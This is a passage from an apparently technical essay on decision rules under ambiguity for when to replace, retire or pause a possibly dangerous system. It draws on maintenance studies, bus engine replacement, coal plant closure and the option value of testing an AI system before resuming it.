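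If the optimist is right, the cautious choice of replacing the machine at 23 months raises the cost moderately, from 0.45 to 0.56 a month. If the pessimist is right, waiting until 45 months raises it from 0.91 to 1.07.

Coolen, in *A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities*, works through a similar case with three invented experts. Each gives a lower and an upper probability that a unit will have failed by 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, with a wider gap where the expert knows less. A failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. Coolen assumes that the hazard rises with age and that only the speed of the rise is uncertain, then calculates the lowest and highest cost rates consistent with each expert's answers. The third expert is the most pessimistic and the least certain, and puts the chance of failure by 6 months between 11 and 47 percent. The best replacement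 age is 15 to 18 months on the most favourable reading of this expert's answers and 9 months on the least favourable. For each of the other two experts, the worst-case cost rate is lowest at 12 months and changes little for several months after that. Since the third expert's worst-case cost rate is the highest of the three at every age, an operator who applied the maxmin rule to all three experts would replace the unit at 9 months. Coolen sees good arguments for 12 or 15 months and leaves the choice to the decision-maker.

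### A dispute about the kind of failure

Now suppose the optimist still expects wear with a characteristic life of 100 months, but the pessimist thinks failure doesn't depend on wear. The pessimist believes the machine has a constant hazard of 2.5 percent a month, perhaps because a chance event can trigger a design flaw at any time. A machine with that hazard lasts 40 months on average.

When the hazard is constant, planned replacements only add to the cost, as the previous section showed. In the pessimist's view, the machine costs 1.62 a month with replacement at 45 months and 1.5 with no planned replacements. The pessimist's cost is again higher than the optimist's at every replacement age, so the maxmin operator follows the pessimist, who now advises never replacing a working machine. An operator who gives the two cost rates equal weight replaces at about 65 months, later than the optimist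 would recommend.

| Rule | Replacement age if experts dispute the speed of wear | Replacement age if one expert sees wear and the other a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the optimist | 45 months | 45 months |
| Average the two cost rates equally | 29 | 65 |
| Smooth model, equal weights, φ(x) = −exp(−x) applied to minus the monthly cost | 28 | 89 |
| Minimax regret | 31 | 75 |
| Maxmin | 23 | never |

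Aversion to ambiguity makes the operator plan for the pessimist's machine. Whether that means replacing earlier or later depends on what would be best for that machine, and a machine can be worse without being worth replacing sooner. The long-run condition from the previous section shows why. Its left-hand side, h(T)M(T) − F(T), starts at zero for a new machine and grows at a rate of h′(T)M(T), where h′ is the rate at which the hazard rises. The best age is therefore where

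∫₀ᵀ h′(t) M(t) dt = c1/(c2 − c1).

The height of the hazard affects this formula only through M(t), the average time in service. A higher hazard makes M(t) smaller, so the integral takes longer to reach its target. If the pessimist agreed with the optimist about wear but added a constant hazard of 1 percent a month, the best age would rise from 45 months to about 49. A pessimist who thinks the hazard rises more steeply will usually arrive at a lower best age, as in the dispute about speed, while one who thinks it is higher by the same amount at every age will arrive at a higher one.

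Running every machine until it fails is an extreme policy. If the optimist is right, it costs the operator 0.68 a month instead of 0.45, and if the pessimist is right, it saves 0.12 a month. Under the minimax regret rule, the operator calculates how much more it would pay at each replacement age than if it had known which expert was right, then picks the age where the larger of the two excesses is smallest. That age is about 75 months, where the excess is 0.045 a month under either expert. An operator who wants protection whichever expert is right may find this rule easier to defend than one that ignores the optimist completely.

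With averaging, the best retirement age rises from 45 months to nearly 140 as the pessimist's weight increases. Once that weight reaches about 86 percent, it is best never to retire the machine. The alpha-maxmin rule again gives the same answers, with α in place of the weight.

Even when experts disagree about how fast a machine wears out, a more pessimistic estimate does not always lead to earlier replacement. If the operator averages the cost rates and gives the pessimist a weight of 20 percent, the best replacement age is about 37 months when the pessimist's estimate of characteristic life is 50 months, and about 26 when it is 20. But when the estimate is 10 months, the best age returns to 45. Machines that bad would fail long before any replacement age that makes sense for the good ones, so the operator gives up on preventing those failures. *Optimum maintenance strategy under uncertainty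 in the lifetime distribution*, a 2015 study of uniform and Weibull lifetimes, confirms that accounting for uncertainty about the parameters changes the best replacement age, and finds a measurable saving from doing so.

### When the operator can also stop for good

So far the operator has had to keep some machine running. Suppose the operator can also retire the system permanently, which costs nothing and earns nothing. Running a series of machines is then worthwhile only if it costs less than the 1 unit a month it earns.

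When the experts dispute the speed of wear, the pessimist's lowest cost is 0.91 a month, which leaves a profit of 0.09. The maxmin operator therefore keeps the series going and replaces each machine at 23 months. The profit would disappear if the pessimist put the characteristic life below about 45 months instead of at 50. Just above that threshold, the operator would replace each machine at about 21 months, but a slightly more pessimistic estimate would lead the operator to stop immediately.

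In the dispute about the kind of failure, the answer reverses. Under the pessimist's constant hazard, every policy costs at least 1.5 a month, while the machine earns only 1. Even a machine the operator already owns and will never replace loses 0.25 a month, because its expected loss from failure is 2.5 percent of 50, or 1.25. The maxmin operator, who would never have replaced a working machine, now retires it at once. An operator who averages with equal weights also retires it, but only narrowly, because the average cost at 65 months is 1.02. If the pessimist's weight is below about 48 percent, the averaging operator keeps the machine running.

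If the pessimist put the constant hazard at only 1.5 percent a month, the maxmin operator would neither replace a working machine nor retire it. Running each machine until it failed would cost 0.9 a month and still make a small profit. That profit disappears once the hazard reaches 1/60, or about 1.7 percent a month.

Ambiguity aversion therefore makes permanent retirement more attractive, but its effect on replacement depends on what the experts disagree about. Retirement has a known value of zero, so doubts about the machine can only make retirement look better. Replacement brings in another machine whose safety is also in doubt. If the doubt is about wear, the new machine is safer than the old one, but if it is about a flaw in the design, the new machine has the same flaw. Before replacing a disputed AI system with a fresh version of it, an operator needs to know which kind of doubt the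 experts have.

### Bus engines and fragile parts

Two studies have calculated replacement rules that guard against errors in an estimated model, and both found cases in which the more cautious rule leads to fewer replacements.

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) returns to a well-known problem in economics. In 1987 John Rust modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a bus fleet. Each month, Zurcher had to decide whether to give a bus basic maintenance, which costs more as mileage accumulates, or to replace its engine, which resets the mileage to zero. Blesch and Eisenhauer use 4,292 monthly observations of 37 of Rust's buses. They study what a manager should do rather than what Zurcher did, and they raise both costs above Rust's estimates because mileage would otherwise have little effect on the decision.

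The unknown is how many miles a bus will cover next month. In the data, a bus covers between 5,000 and 10,000 miles in about 60 percent of months, and more than 10,000 in only 1.2 percent. The usual approach is to treat these estimated frequencies as the truth and calculate the best rule from them. This is the plug-in rule. A robust rule instead assumes the worst distribution in an ambiguity set around the estimates. Blesch and Eisenhauer measure how far a distribution q is from the estimated p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and let in every q for which

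Σ q ln(q/p) ≤ F⁻¹(ω)/(2N).

Here N is the number of observations, and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the chi-squared distribution function. The confidence level ω determines the size of the set, which should contain the true distribution with a probability of roughly ω. The operator considers only the estimated distribution when ω = 0 and every distribution when ω = 1. More data shrinks the set. Blesch and Eisenhauer set N at 55, the average number of observations for each level of mileage. In the worst case at ω = 0.95, the chance of exceeding 10,000 miles in a month is 2.5 percent, roughly double the estimate. With about half the data, it reaches 3.2 percent.

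The robust rules delay replacement. At 75,000 miles, a manager chooses maintenance over a new engine 25 percent of the time under the plug-in rule, 33 percent under the robust rule with ω = 0.5, and 43 percent under the robust rule with ω = 0.95. In a simulation of one bus, the manager replaces the first engine after 20 months, at 60,000 miles, under the plug-in rule, and four months later under the robust rule with ω = 0.95.

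This may seem to contradict the dispute about speed, in which faster wear meant earlier replacement. A simplified version of the model resolves the conflict. Suppose a bus covers m steps of 5,000 miles each month, and the manager replaces its engine after X steps. With the study's costs, maintenance averages 0.2X a month and engines cost 50m/X a month. The total is lowest when

X = √(250m).

With the average use in the data, this gives a best replacement mileage of about 62,000 miles. If use doubled, the best mileage would rise by 41 percent, because a new engine would not stay new for long, but the bus would reach that mileage 29 percent sooner. A manager who plans for heavy use therefore chooses a higher mileage. If use turns out to be ordinary, the engine stays in longer than it would have if the manager had planned for ordinary use.

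Whether a robust rule does better than the plug-in rule depends on how wrong the estimates are. Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months under each rule. The plug-in rule must do better if the estimates are right, but it performs about 14 percent worse than the manager would have expected if the truth is the worst case at a confidence level of 0.95. The robust rule with ω = 0.5 does better than the plug-in rule once the truth is as bad as the worst case at a confidence level of about 0.2. For the more cautious rule, with ω = 0.95, that level is about 0.5.

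They also asked how much robustness a manager should choose before seeing any data. For each of many possible distributions of monthly use, they drew 100 samples of 55 observations, worked out the rule each sample would lead to, and averaged the results. The best confidence level was 0.36 for a manager who wants to maximise the minimum performance, 0.1 for one who wants to minimise the largest regret, and zero for one who averages over all the distributions with equal weight. So even a manager who cares only about the worst outcome should guard against distributions much less severe than the worst imaginable one.

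A newer study by Shahri Majarshin, Marandi and colleagues, *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance*, includes an explicit failed state, which makes it closer to the problem of a dangerous machine. The machine will run for 30 months and depends on one critical part. A monthly inspection shows which of six conditions the part is in, from new to failed. Running the machine costs nothing when the part is new, but the cost rises steeply to 36 a month when the part has failed. A new part costs 17. The operator uses 3,000 past observations to estimate how quickly parts deteriorate, then either trusts the estimates or guards against the worst case in a set of plausible alternatives, called an ambiguity set.

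For a fragile part, which lasts two months or less on average, more robustness means fewer replacements, and at the cautious extreme the operator makes none. A new fragile part has a 45 percent chance of having failed by the next inspection. Replacing a failed part saves 14.6 on average at that inspection but has a price of 17, so replacement is worthwhile only if the new part is still working some time later. If the operator assumes that new parts are even worse than the data suggest, replacement is no longer worthwhile.

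For a moderately durable part, robustness led to fewer replacements when the data were roughly accurate, but to more when the data overstated the part's average life by about 10 percent. For sturdy parts, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

For an operator worried about catastrophes, low variance in cost is not a sign of safety. One of the robust rules for the fragile part cuts the standard deviation of total cost by about 70 percent while raising the average by only 6 percent. But the costs of a policy of no replacements vary little because the part is nearly always broken. That policy costs 1,058.87 on average, close to the 1,080 that a machine would cost if it spent all 30 months with a failed part.

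Shahri Majarshin and colleagues found that when the data were biased, the robust rules did generally have lower costs than the rule that used the estimates as given, except at confidence levels above 90 percent. With 50,000 observations, all the rules nearly converged. With very few observations, a robust rule could recommend replacing a part in middling condition while leaving a more deteriorated one alone. Before acting on such a recommendation, an operator should suspect a fault in the model.

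### One rate for every machine, or a new one each time

Both studies use a mathematical shortcut called rectangularity, which lets the worst case be chosen separately for each condition of the machine, as if bad luck at one age were unrelated to bad luck at another. This shortcut also rules out learning from experience. Blesch and Eisenhauer acknowledge that it does not fit their simulated buses, whose use follows the same distribution at every mileage, but they need it to make the problem solvable.

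The shortcut can produce a machine that no expert believes in. In the dispute between wear and a constant hazard, it uses the higher hazard at each age, which is the pessimist's 2.5 percent until month 125 and the optimist's rising hazard afterwards. The best replacement age for this composite machine is about 151 months, although the optimist recommends 45 months and the pessimist recommends never replacing it. The error would matter little in practice, since only about 2 percent of machines would survive to 151 months, but it shows that taking the worst case at each age is different from taking the view of the expert whose overall forecast is worst.

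The same distinction matters for a series of machines. One expert may be right about every machine the operator will ever run, as when all versions share a flaw in their design or training method. Or the failure rate may be high for some machines and low for others, as when a flaw comes from an accident during the making of one unit, and each replacement's rate is then drawn independently.

The experts in the earlier example put the monthly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and 0.01 percent, and each estimate gets equal weight. If one estimate is right for all 120 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is the average of 70 percent and 1 percent, or about 36 percent. If the rate is instead redrawn from the two estimates every month, the chance is 0.505 percent each month and about 46 percent over the 120 months. Redrawing it once a year gives 45 percent, and redrawing it every 40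 months gives 42 percent.

The average monthly hazard at the start is the same in all these cases. If the operator could restart after each catastrophe, the expected number over 120 months would also be the same, at about 0.6. But when the dispute persists, the catastrophes are concentrated in the cases where the pessimist is right, and one operator may suffer several. When the hazard is drawn again each month, they are spread more evenly, so more operators suffer at least one. Persistence therefore lowers the overall chance of a catastrophe that can happen only once. A long record without failure is evidence about the future only when the dispute persists.

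For the replacement decision, the difference can be larger. Suppose each new machine has an equal chance of being the optimist's kind, which wears out, or the pessimist's kind, with its constant hazard of 2.5 percent a month. The operator cannot tell them apart. The long-run cost is then the average cost of a machine divided by its average time in service, with both averages taken over the two kinds:

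C(T) = [10 + 50 × (F₁ + F₂)/2] / [(M₁ + M₂)/2].

The average reaches its minimum of 0.87 a month at about 76 months. When the dispute persists, the lowest average is 1.02 a month. An operator that can retire machines permanently should therefore keep running them in the first case and stop in the second, even though it gives each kind of machine a 50 percent chance in both.

The reason is that bad machines fail sooner. With replacement at 76 months, a machine with the constant hazard stays in service for 34 months on average, and one that wears out stays for 64. If the type of each replacement is drawn independently, the operator spends only about 35 percent of its time with constant-hazard machines. But each failed machine is replaced by another of the same type if the pessimist is right about every machine.

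When the dispute is about the speed of wear, it makes little difference whether we assume fresh draws or a persistent dispute. The best age is about 31 months with fresh draws and 29 with a persistent dispute, and the costs are within 2 percent of each other.

Ambiguity aversion also has no effect when each machine is a fresh draw from known proportions. An operator who knows that half of all machines are bad faces risk rather than ambiguity, and the good and bad draws will average out over a long series. When the dispute persists, the operator gets only one draw, so there is no series to average over.

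An operator who can watch a machine deteriorate can also learn how fast it wears while it is running. *Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) studies components that each wear at their own hidden rate, drawn from a known distribution. Sensors show how much damage a component has accumulated, and the component fails when the damage passes a threshold. Under the paper's policy, the operator estimates the component's rate from the sensor data and replaces the component once its damage comes within a safety margin of the threshold. The margin is the one that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. The paper compares the policy's cost per month with that of an imaginary operator who knows every component's true rate. The difference shrinks to zero as failure thresholds and costs grow in proportion, so that components last many inspection periods, provided that the estimates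 converge on the true rates as data accumulate.

That is encouraging for turbine operators, who can detect blade wear from vibration and temperature. It is less helpful to an operator whose system might fail without visible deterioration, or whose experts disagree about the distribution used to calculate the rates.

### Asking engineers how long machines last

The operator has to find out what its experts believe before it can resolve their disagreement. Van Noortwijk, Dekker and colleagues (1992) designed a method for this in *Expert Judgment in Maintenance Optimization*, after Shell's laboratory in Amsterdam developed software for planning maintenance. The main obstacle had been estimating lifetime distributions. Well-maintained equipment seldom fails, so there is little data, and when something fails too often, engineers may modify it, which makes the old data less relevant. Usually no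 more than five people know a component, and they have little statistical training and not much time.

In this method, each expert imagines 100 new components and says how many will fail in each of five periods, the last open-ended. The method avoids direct questions about probabilities or parameters because many people without technical training are familiar with histograms, and earlier research found that people judge small chances better when they hear "one in one thousand" than "0.001".

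By asking these questions, an operator would also learn which kind of dispute it has. In the example, the optimist would expect about 6 of 100 machines to fail in the first 24 months and 15 in the next 24. The pessimist with the constant hazard would expect 45 and then 25. The pessimist's second number is lower only because fewer machines are left. The pessimist expects 45 percent of the surviving machines to fail in each period, while the optimist expects that share to rise from 6 to 16 percent. An operator who asked only for the average life would hear 89 months from the optimist and 40 from the pessimist, and might wrongly conclude that the pessimist wanted earlier replacements.

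Van Noortwijk and colleagues combined the experts' histograms in a linear pool, or weighted average. They rejected weights based on experts' ratings of themselves or each other because nobody has defined what a fair rating would be. They also rejected weights that the operator updates according to how well each expert predicts, because an expert could maximise their expected weight by putting all their probability on the most likely period. They instead chose the weights that give the recorded failures and replacements the highest probability under the pooled histogram.

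They illustrate this with four invented experts, who expect between 16 and 36 percent of components to fail within eight years. Of the ten components on record, two failed, after 1.92 and 7.69 years, and maintenance staff replaced the other eight while they still worked. The expert who expects the most failures gets a weight of 81 percent, and two of the others get almost nothing. The pooled chance of failure within eight years is 32 percent, compared with 23.5 percent if all four experts had equal weight. Judging the experts one at a time by the same record would give the most pessimistic expert a weight of only 43 percent.

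Two failures are a weak basis for such lopsided weights, and the method works even worse for catastrophes. If no system has ever failed, the weights that make that record most probable put everything on the most optimistic expert. With the experts who say 1 percent and 0.01 percent a month, this method would give the optimist all the weight after a single month without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, starting from equal weights, would cut the pessimist's share only from 50 percent to 49.75 percent. An operator with a clean record should therefore not set the weights this way.

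The method lets the operator decide how much weight to give the experts' opinions relative to new data. In the example, the pooled opinion counts as much as observations of about 34 components. Adding records for five more components, including one failure after 7.25 years, raises the chance of failure between the sixth and eighth years only from 14.5 to 16.7 percent.

An operator who puts a pooled histogram into the long-run formula also assumes that every new machine is a fresh draw from the experts' opinions. In the example, this gives 76 months and a profitable series. If one expert is right about all the machines, the operator should instead calculate each expert's cost rate separately and then combine the rates.

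Another approach keeps the disagreement visible. Coolen describes two ways to combine experts' lower and upper probabilities. The first takes the lowest lower probability and the highest upper one, so the range covers every expert's view. The second takes the highest lower probability and the lowest upper one, which can produce a contradiction. In the example with three experts, one thinks the chance that the unit fails within 24 months is at most 78 percent, and another thinks it is at least 80 percent. Coolen considers this contradiction useful because it shows the operator that the experts really disagree. A linear pool would give a number between the two and hide the conflict.

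New data can shrink these ranges quickly. For a fourth expert, who was very unsure, the cost of replacing at 15 months was between 0.09 and 0.23. After ten observed failures, at an average age of 15 months, it was between 0.11 and 0.13.

### Replacing later in order to learn

How quickly an operator learns about its machines' lifetimes depends partly on the age at which it replaces them. De Jonge, Dijkstra and Romeijnders (2015), in *Cost benefits of postponing time-based maintenance under lifetime distribution uncertainty*, point out that the usual methods overlook this. An operator that replaces machines early sees few failures and learns little about how long they would have lasted. Postponing the first replacements leads to more breakdowns and higher costs at the start, but it reduces the operator's uncertainty much faster and improves its later decisions.

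Suppose the operator starts by giving equal weight to the two experts who disagree about the speed of wear. If a machine survives to 23 months, the probability that the pessimist is right falls only from 50 to 46 percent. If it survives to 45 months, that probability falls to 35 percent. An operator who chooses the cautious age of 23 months because the speed of wear is uncertain will therefore be almost as uncertain about it when the machine is retired.

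How much the operator should pay to learn which expert is right depends on how it could use that information. In this dispute, an operator who knew would save only 0.03 a month compared with replacing at 29 months, so a few extra failures while learning could easily cost more than the information is worth. The information is worth much more in the dispute between wear and a constant hazard, with permanent retirement available. There, an operator who gives the experts equal weight and cannot learn retires immediately and earns nothing. One who knew the truth would run the series if the optimist were right, at a profit of 0.55 a month, and retire if the pessimist were right, for an average gain of 0.27 a month.

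Such an operator could run its current machine for 24 months and retire for good if it fails. If the pessimist is right, the trial loses about 4.5 units on average. If the machine survives, the probability that the pessimist is right falls to about 37 percent, below the 48 percent at which running stops being worthwhile. The operator can then continue with a series it would otherwise have abandoned.

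This gain depends on whether the operator can afford the failures. De Jonge and colleagues consider maintenance that is repeated many times, so the operator can recover the cost of an early breakdown by making better decisions later. In the example, a failure does damage equal to 50 months of earnings, which the operator can absorb over a long series of repetitions. If the damage were 500 months of earnings, the same 24-month trial would lose about 208 units on average if the pessimist were right, and about 4 even if the optimist were right. An operator facing a loss of that size would need evidence that does not come from running the machine.

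## A coal plant that closes once, while evidence arrives

Some evidence about a system arrives whether or not the system is running. The owner of a coal plant wants to know how expensive governments will make carbon dioxide emissions. The owner can learn about this by watching the country's emissions, but learns little from running the plant. Flora and Tankov (2023), in *Green investment and asset stranding under transition scenario uncertainty*, worked out when such an owner should close the plant for good. Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, asked how the closing date changes if the owner distrusts the probabilities used in the calculation.

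The plant's owner risks a financial loss rather than a catastrophe, but is otherwise in much the same position as an AI operator with two experts who disagree. The forecasts differ widely, nobody can say how likely each one is, and closure is permanent.

### Six futures for one plant

The plant in both studies is in Germany, has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts, and has 30 years of life left from 2020. Its yearly profit depends on the prices of electricity, coal and carbon, which fluctuate around long-run paths that depend on climate policy. Flora and Tankov take these paths from six scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors. The results below assume that the owner knows which scenario is true, cannot sell the plant, and does not have to pay to dismantle it.

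| Scenario | Best time to close | Value of the plant (€ million) | Value if it runs for all 30 years (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | year 30 | 2,777 | 2,777 |
| Delayed transition | year 11 | 992 | −28,319 |
| Below 2 °C | year 11 | 426 | −1,942 |
| National pledges | year 9 | 254 | −1,191 |
| Net zero 2050 | year 1 | −15 | −26,937 |
| Divergent net zero | year 1 | −315 | −40,080 |

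In the last of these, "divergent net zero", governments act at once to limit warming to 1.5 °C but spread the effort unevenly across the economy. Its carbon price is the highest of the six. An owner who wrongly expects current policies to continue could lose €40 billion, while one who wrongly expects divergent net zero would give up a plant worth almost €2.8 billion.

### Closing the plant when the scenario must be learned

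The owner's task is an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing the best moment to end something when the future is uncertain. The owner looks for the closing rule τ that maximises

E[ Σ βᵗ g(Xₜ) − β^τ K(τ) ], with the sum running from year 1 to year τ.

Here g(Xₜ) is the profit in year t at that year's prices, β discounts later years, and K(τ) is the cost of dismantling the plant in year τ. The rule may depend only on what the owner has seen by year τ.

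Each year the owner compares Germany's emissions from energy production with the figure that each scenario predicts. Bayes' rule then gives

new weight on scenario i ∝ old weight × exp(−(S − μᵢ)²/(2σ²)),

where S is the observed emissions, μᵢ is the prediction of scenario i, and σ is the size of the random yearly variation. Flora and Tankov estimate σ at about 109 million tonnes from German data for 1970 to 2018. Suppose two scenarios differ by 109 million tonnes in their predictions for a year, and emissions land exactly on one of them. The odds in favour of that scenario rise by a factor of only 1.6. If the predictions differ by twice as much, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. (These factors are the author's own calculation.)

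Some scenarios cannot be distinguished in time to decide when to close the plant. Emissions are the same under the delayed transition and current policies for the first ten years, because the delayed transition only introduces strict policies after 2030. Yet the plant should close in year 11 under the delayed transition and run until year 30 under current policies.

The plant is worth 25 percent less if its owner has to learn the scenario from emissions instead of knowing it. Mazzon and Tankov show that when divergent net zero is the true scenario, an owner who knows this closes the plant at once, while an owner who has to learn it closes the plant between the second and the eighth year. Running the plant at a loss for those years is reasonable because the early evidence is also consistent with a scenario in which the plant should run for decades, and closing it would give that up for good.

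### When the owner distrusts the probabilities

Mazzon and Tankov add aversion to ambiguity with the smooth model. They use a power function where the earlier examples used an exponential one. The owner chooses the closing rule that maximises

( Σ Pᵢ × Vᵢ^ρ )^(1/ρ),

where Pᵢ is the reference probability of scenario i and Vᵢ is what the rule is worth on average if scenario i is true. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of ρ mean more aversion. If a plan is worth 100 in one scenario and 25 in another, with equal probabilities, an owner with ρ = 1 values it at 62.5 and one with ρ = −1 values it at 40. As ρ falls without limit, the value approaches 25, which is the maxmin answer.

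This problem is hard to solve directly. The standard method for stopping problems works backwards from the final year, averaging over what might happen next. It fails here because the owner first works out a separate value for each scenario over the plant's whole life, and only then applies the power function. Mazzon and Tankov get round this by proving that the owner can do the following instead:

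1. Pick a set of weights Q for the scenarios, which may differ from the reference probabilities P.
2. Solve the ordinary stopping problem, with Bayesian learning, for an owner who believes Q.
3. Multiply the result by a penalty factor that grows as Q moves away from P.
4. Repeat with other weights until the penalised value is as low as possible.

In the author's own example with 100 and 25, the lowest value for ρ = −1 comes from giving the bad scenario a weight of 16/17, or 94 percent. The plan's average value is then 29.4, and multiplying it by the penalty factor of 1.36 gives 40 again. So an averse owner behaves like an ordinary Bayesian who starts out more pessimistic.

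The proof first lets the owner choose closing dates partly by lottery, which makes the set of plans smooth enough to apply a theorem on swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum. It then shows that, with a finite number of scenarios, some plan without a lottery does just as well in each. For the coal plant, the calculation took about 40 seconds on a laptop for each set of weights, and the search needed around 100 sets. The method assumes that the owner commits to a plan at the start, since an owner with these preferences may later want to change it.

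Strong aversion puts a high weight on the divergent net zero scenario, brings closure forward and lowers the plant's value by a further 10 to 20 percent. Most of the loss in value comes from not knowing which scenario applies, and a Bayesian owner loses just as much from that.

The earlier closures depend partly on Mazzon and Tankov's assumption that the owner can sell the plant at any time for 30 percent of its original cost, whichever scenario is true. They need this assumption because the power function only works if every scenario can give a positive value, and without a sale the plant loses money in the divergent net zero scenario even under the best plan. But few people would buy a coal plant if carbon prices were very high. If the sale price also depended on the scenario, selling would protect the owner less, and aversion might bring closure forward by less.

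An operator facing a catastrophe cannot use the power function, because running the system has a negative value under the pessimist's estimate. The exponential version still works and can be reweighted in the same way. An operator who gives the pessimist a weight of 5 percent and uses φ(x) = −exp(−x) in effect gives the pessimist 88 percent when valuing a month of running the system (the author's calculation).

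### Why learning delays closure and aversion hastens it

The coal plant's owner has a reason to wait, because closure is permanent and next year's emissions may show that the plant has a long future. But if the owner is averse to uncertainty, that is a reason to close the plant and take the sale price, which is the same in every scenario, whereas the value of staying open varies.

Learning favours whichever choice the owner can still undo, which for a coal plant is staying open, while aversion favours whichever choice has a known value, which here is the sale. The direction of both effects therefore depends on the problem. Mazzon and Tankov find the same aversion effect for an investor who owns a stock that grows by −5, 5 or 15 percent a year and must infer the growth rate from the stock's price. More averse investors sell sooner, after a smaller fall in the price.

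Risk with known odds also delays closure. Rhoden (2026), in *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, models 850 plants whose owners decide every five years whether to close for good. The carbon price moves at random between three levels, and Rhoden widens the gap between them without changing the expected price. If the price is certain, a typical hard-coal plant should close once the price reaches €41.9 a tonne. If the price can swing 50 percent either way, the threshold rises 12 percent to €46.9, because an owner who waits may see the price fall back. A swing of 25 percent raises the threshold by about 6 percent. An owner facing "more uncertainty" therefore has reason to wait longer if that means a wider range of outcomes with known odds, but to close earlier if it means doubt about the odds themselves.

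### What a clean record teaches

The coal owner learns from emissions that somebody else measures. Consider again the operator whose system earns 1 unit a month and may cause a catastrophe costing 500, with a monthly chance of 1 percent according to one expert and 0.01 percent according to the other. If this operator has no other source of evidence, it can learn only by running the system and seeing whether it survives. (The calculations for this operator, here and below, are the author's own, and none of them discounts the future.)

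A month without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the optimist. Its probability is 99 percent if the pessimist is right and 99.99 percent if the optimist is right, so it multiplies the odds on the pessimist by 0.99/0.9999, a reduction of about 1 percent. At that rate, the pessimist's weight takes about 145 months, or twelve years, to fall from 50 percent to 19 percent, where the expected benefit of running for another month equals the expected harm. If the pessimist is right, the chance of a catastrophe during those years is 77 percent.

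The operator might still accept the gamble if the reward for surviving were large enough. Suppose the system stops for good at the first catastrophe and would otherwise be useful for another ten years. Running it is then worth about +113 units if the optimist is right and −280 if the pessimist is, an average of −83 with equal weights. The average is positive only if the system would stay useful for more than about 35 years (424 months). The prospect of learning helps an operator who already leans towards the optimist. With ten years of use ahead, running the system is worthwhile if the pessimist's weight is below 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for a single month.

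Near-misses can provide evidence sooner. If both experts agree that a visible but harmless incident is ten times as likely as a catastrophe, then 14 months without an incident are as reassuring as 145 months without a catastrophe. If the pessimist is right, the chance of a catastrophe in those 14 months is 13 percent. But this works only if the experts agree on the ratio of incidents to catastrophes, and they may not.

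### The price of a pause

Now suppose the operator can pause the system for six months to test it, and that the system does no harm while paused. It will be obsolete in ten years either way, so a pause leaves 114 months of use. Those months are worth about +108 if the optimist is right and −273 if the pessimist is.

A perfect test shows which expert is right. The operator then resumes running the system if the optimist is right and retires it if the pessimist is right. With equal weight on each expert, the pause is worth half of 108, or about 54 units, compared with 0 for retiring the system immediately and −83 for running it immediately. The operator should pay up to 54 units for the test, or four and a half years of the system's earnings.

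Real tests make errors. Suppose the test gives the right verdict with a probability of 90 percent, whichever expert is right. A favourable verdict then lowers the pessimist's weight from 50 to 10 percent. Survival alone would take more than 18 years to do that. The test sometimes clears a dangerous system and sometimes condemns a safe one, so the value of the pause falls to

½ × (0.9 × 108 − 0.1 × 273) ≈ 35 units,

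before paying for the test.

The table adds a cost of 10 units for the test and, in one row, 50 units for restarting the system, perhaps because customers have left. The last column gives the weights on the pessimist for which pausing is better than both running and retiring.

| Six-month pause | Value with equal weights | Pausing is best if the pessimist's weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, free | +54 | above 2% |
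| Perfect test, costs 10 | +44 | 5% to 91% |
| Test right 90% of the time, costs 10 | +25 | 10% to 70% |
| The same, with a restart cost of 50 | about 0 | 23% to 50% |
| Test right 75% of the time, costs 10 | −4 | 17% to 47% |

Pausing is most useful in the middle of the range, where the experts' dispute matters to the decision. An operator who is nearly sure which expert is right has little to gain from a test.

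A weak test can be worth nothing even if it is free. If a test is right 70 percent of the time, a favourable verdict lowers the pessimist's weight only to 30 percent. Running the system for the remaining 114 months is worthwhile only if that weight is below about 28 percent, so the operator would retire the system whatever the verdict. Two such tests can be useful together, but not if they share the same blind spot. If their errors are independent and the operator resumes only after two favourable verdicts, the two pauses are worth about 13 units.

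Clearing a dangerous system does more harm than condemning a safe one. With equal weights, the operator loses about 1.4 units for each percentage point of dangerous systems that the test clears, and about 0.5 for each point of safe systems that it condemns. If the test is right 90 percent of the time, the operator gains about 1.9 units from an extra percentage point of accuracy and loses about 0.4 from an extra month of pause, so it should be willing to pause for about five months longer to gain that point.

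### Where the idea of option value comes from

Economists first analysed this kind of value in decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop land now or later but can never undo the development. The planner does not know how much people will value the wilderness in future, but may find out. This planner should place a higher value on leaving the land alone than one who ignores the chance to learn. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

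Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment, and an opportunity to learn, but not aversion to uncertainty. Even a planner who maximises the average outcome should therefore count it, so an operator who adds the value of a pause to its calculation is not counting caution twice.

The argument supports keeping options open, though it is often taken as support for conservation. Arrow and Fisher's planner can undo a decision to preserve the land, whereas the coal owner can undo a decision to keep polluting. The operator of a dangerous system can undo neither a catastrophe nor retirement. A pause avoids both, so it can be better than either running the system or retiring it.

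Investment theory has a similar concept, which Dixit and Pindyck developed for firms that can postpone a project. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two are related. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from waiting.

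For an operator who would otherwise run the system, pausing to test it is worth less than the test alone. Suppose the pessimist's weight is 10 percent and the perfect test is free. Running at once is worth 74 units and pausing is worth 97, so the pause gains 23. For an operator who has already paused, the test is worth 27. The difference of 4 is the loss from being idle for six months, which a company leaves out if it quotes the value of its test as the value of its pause.

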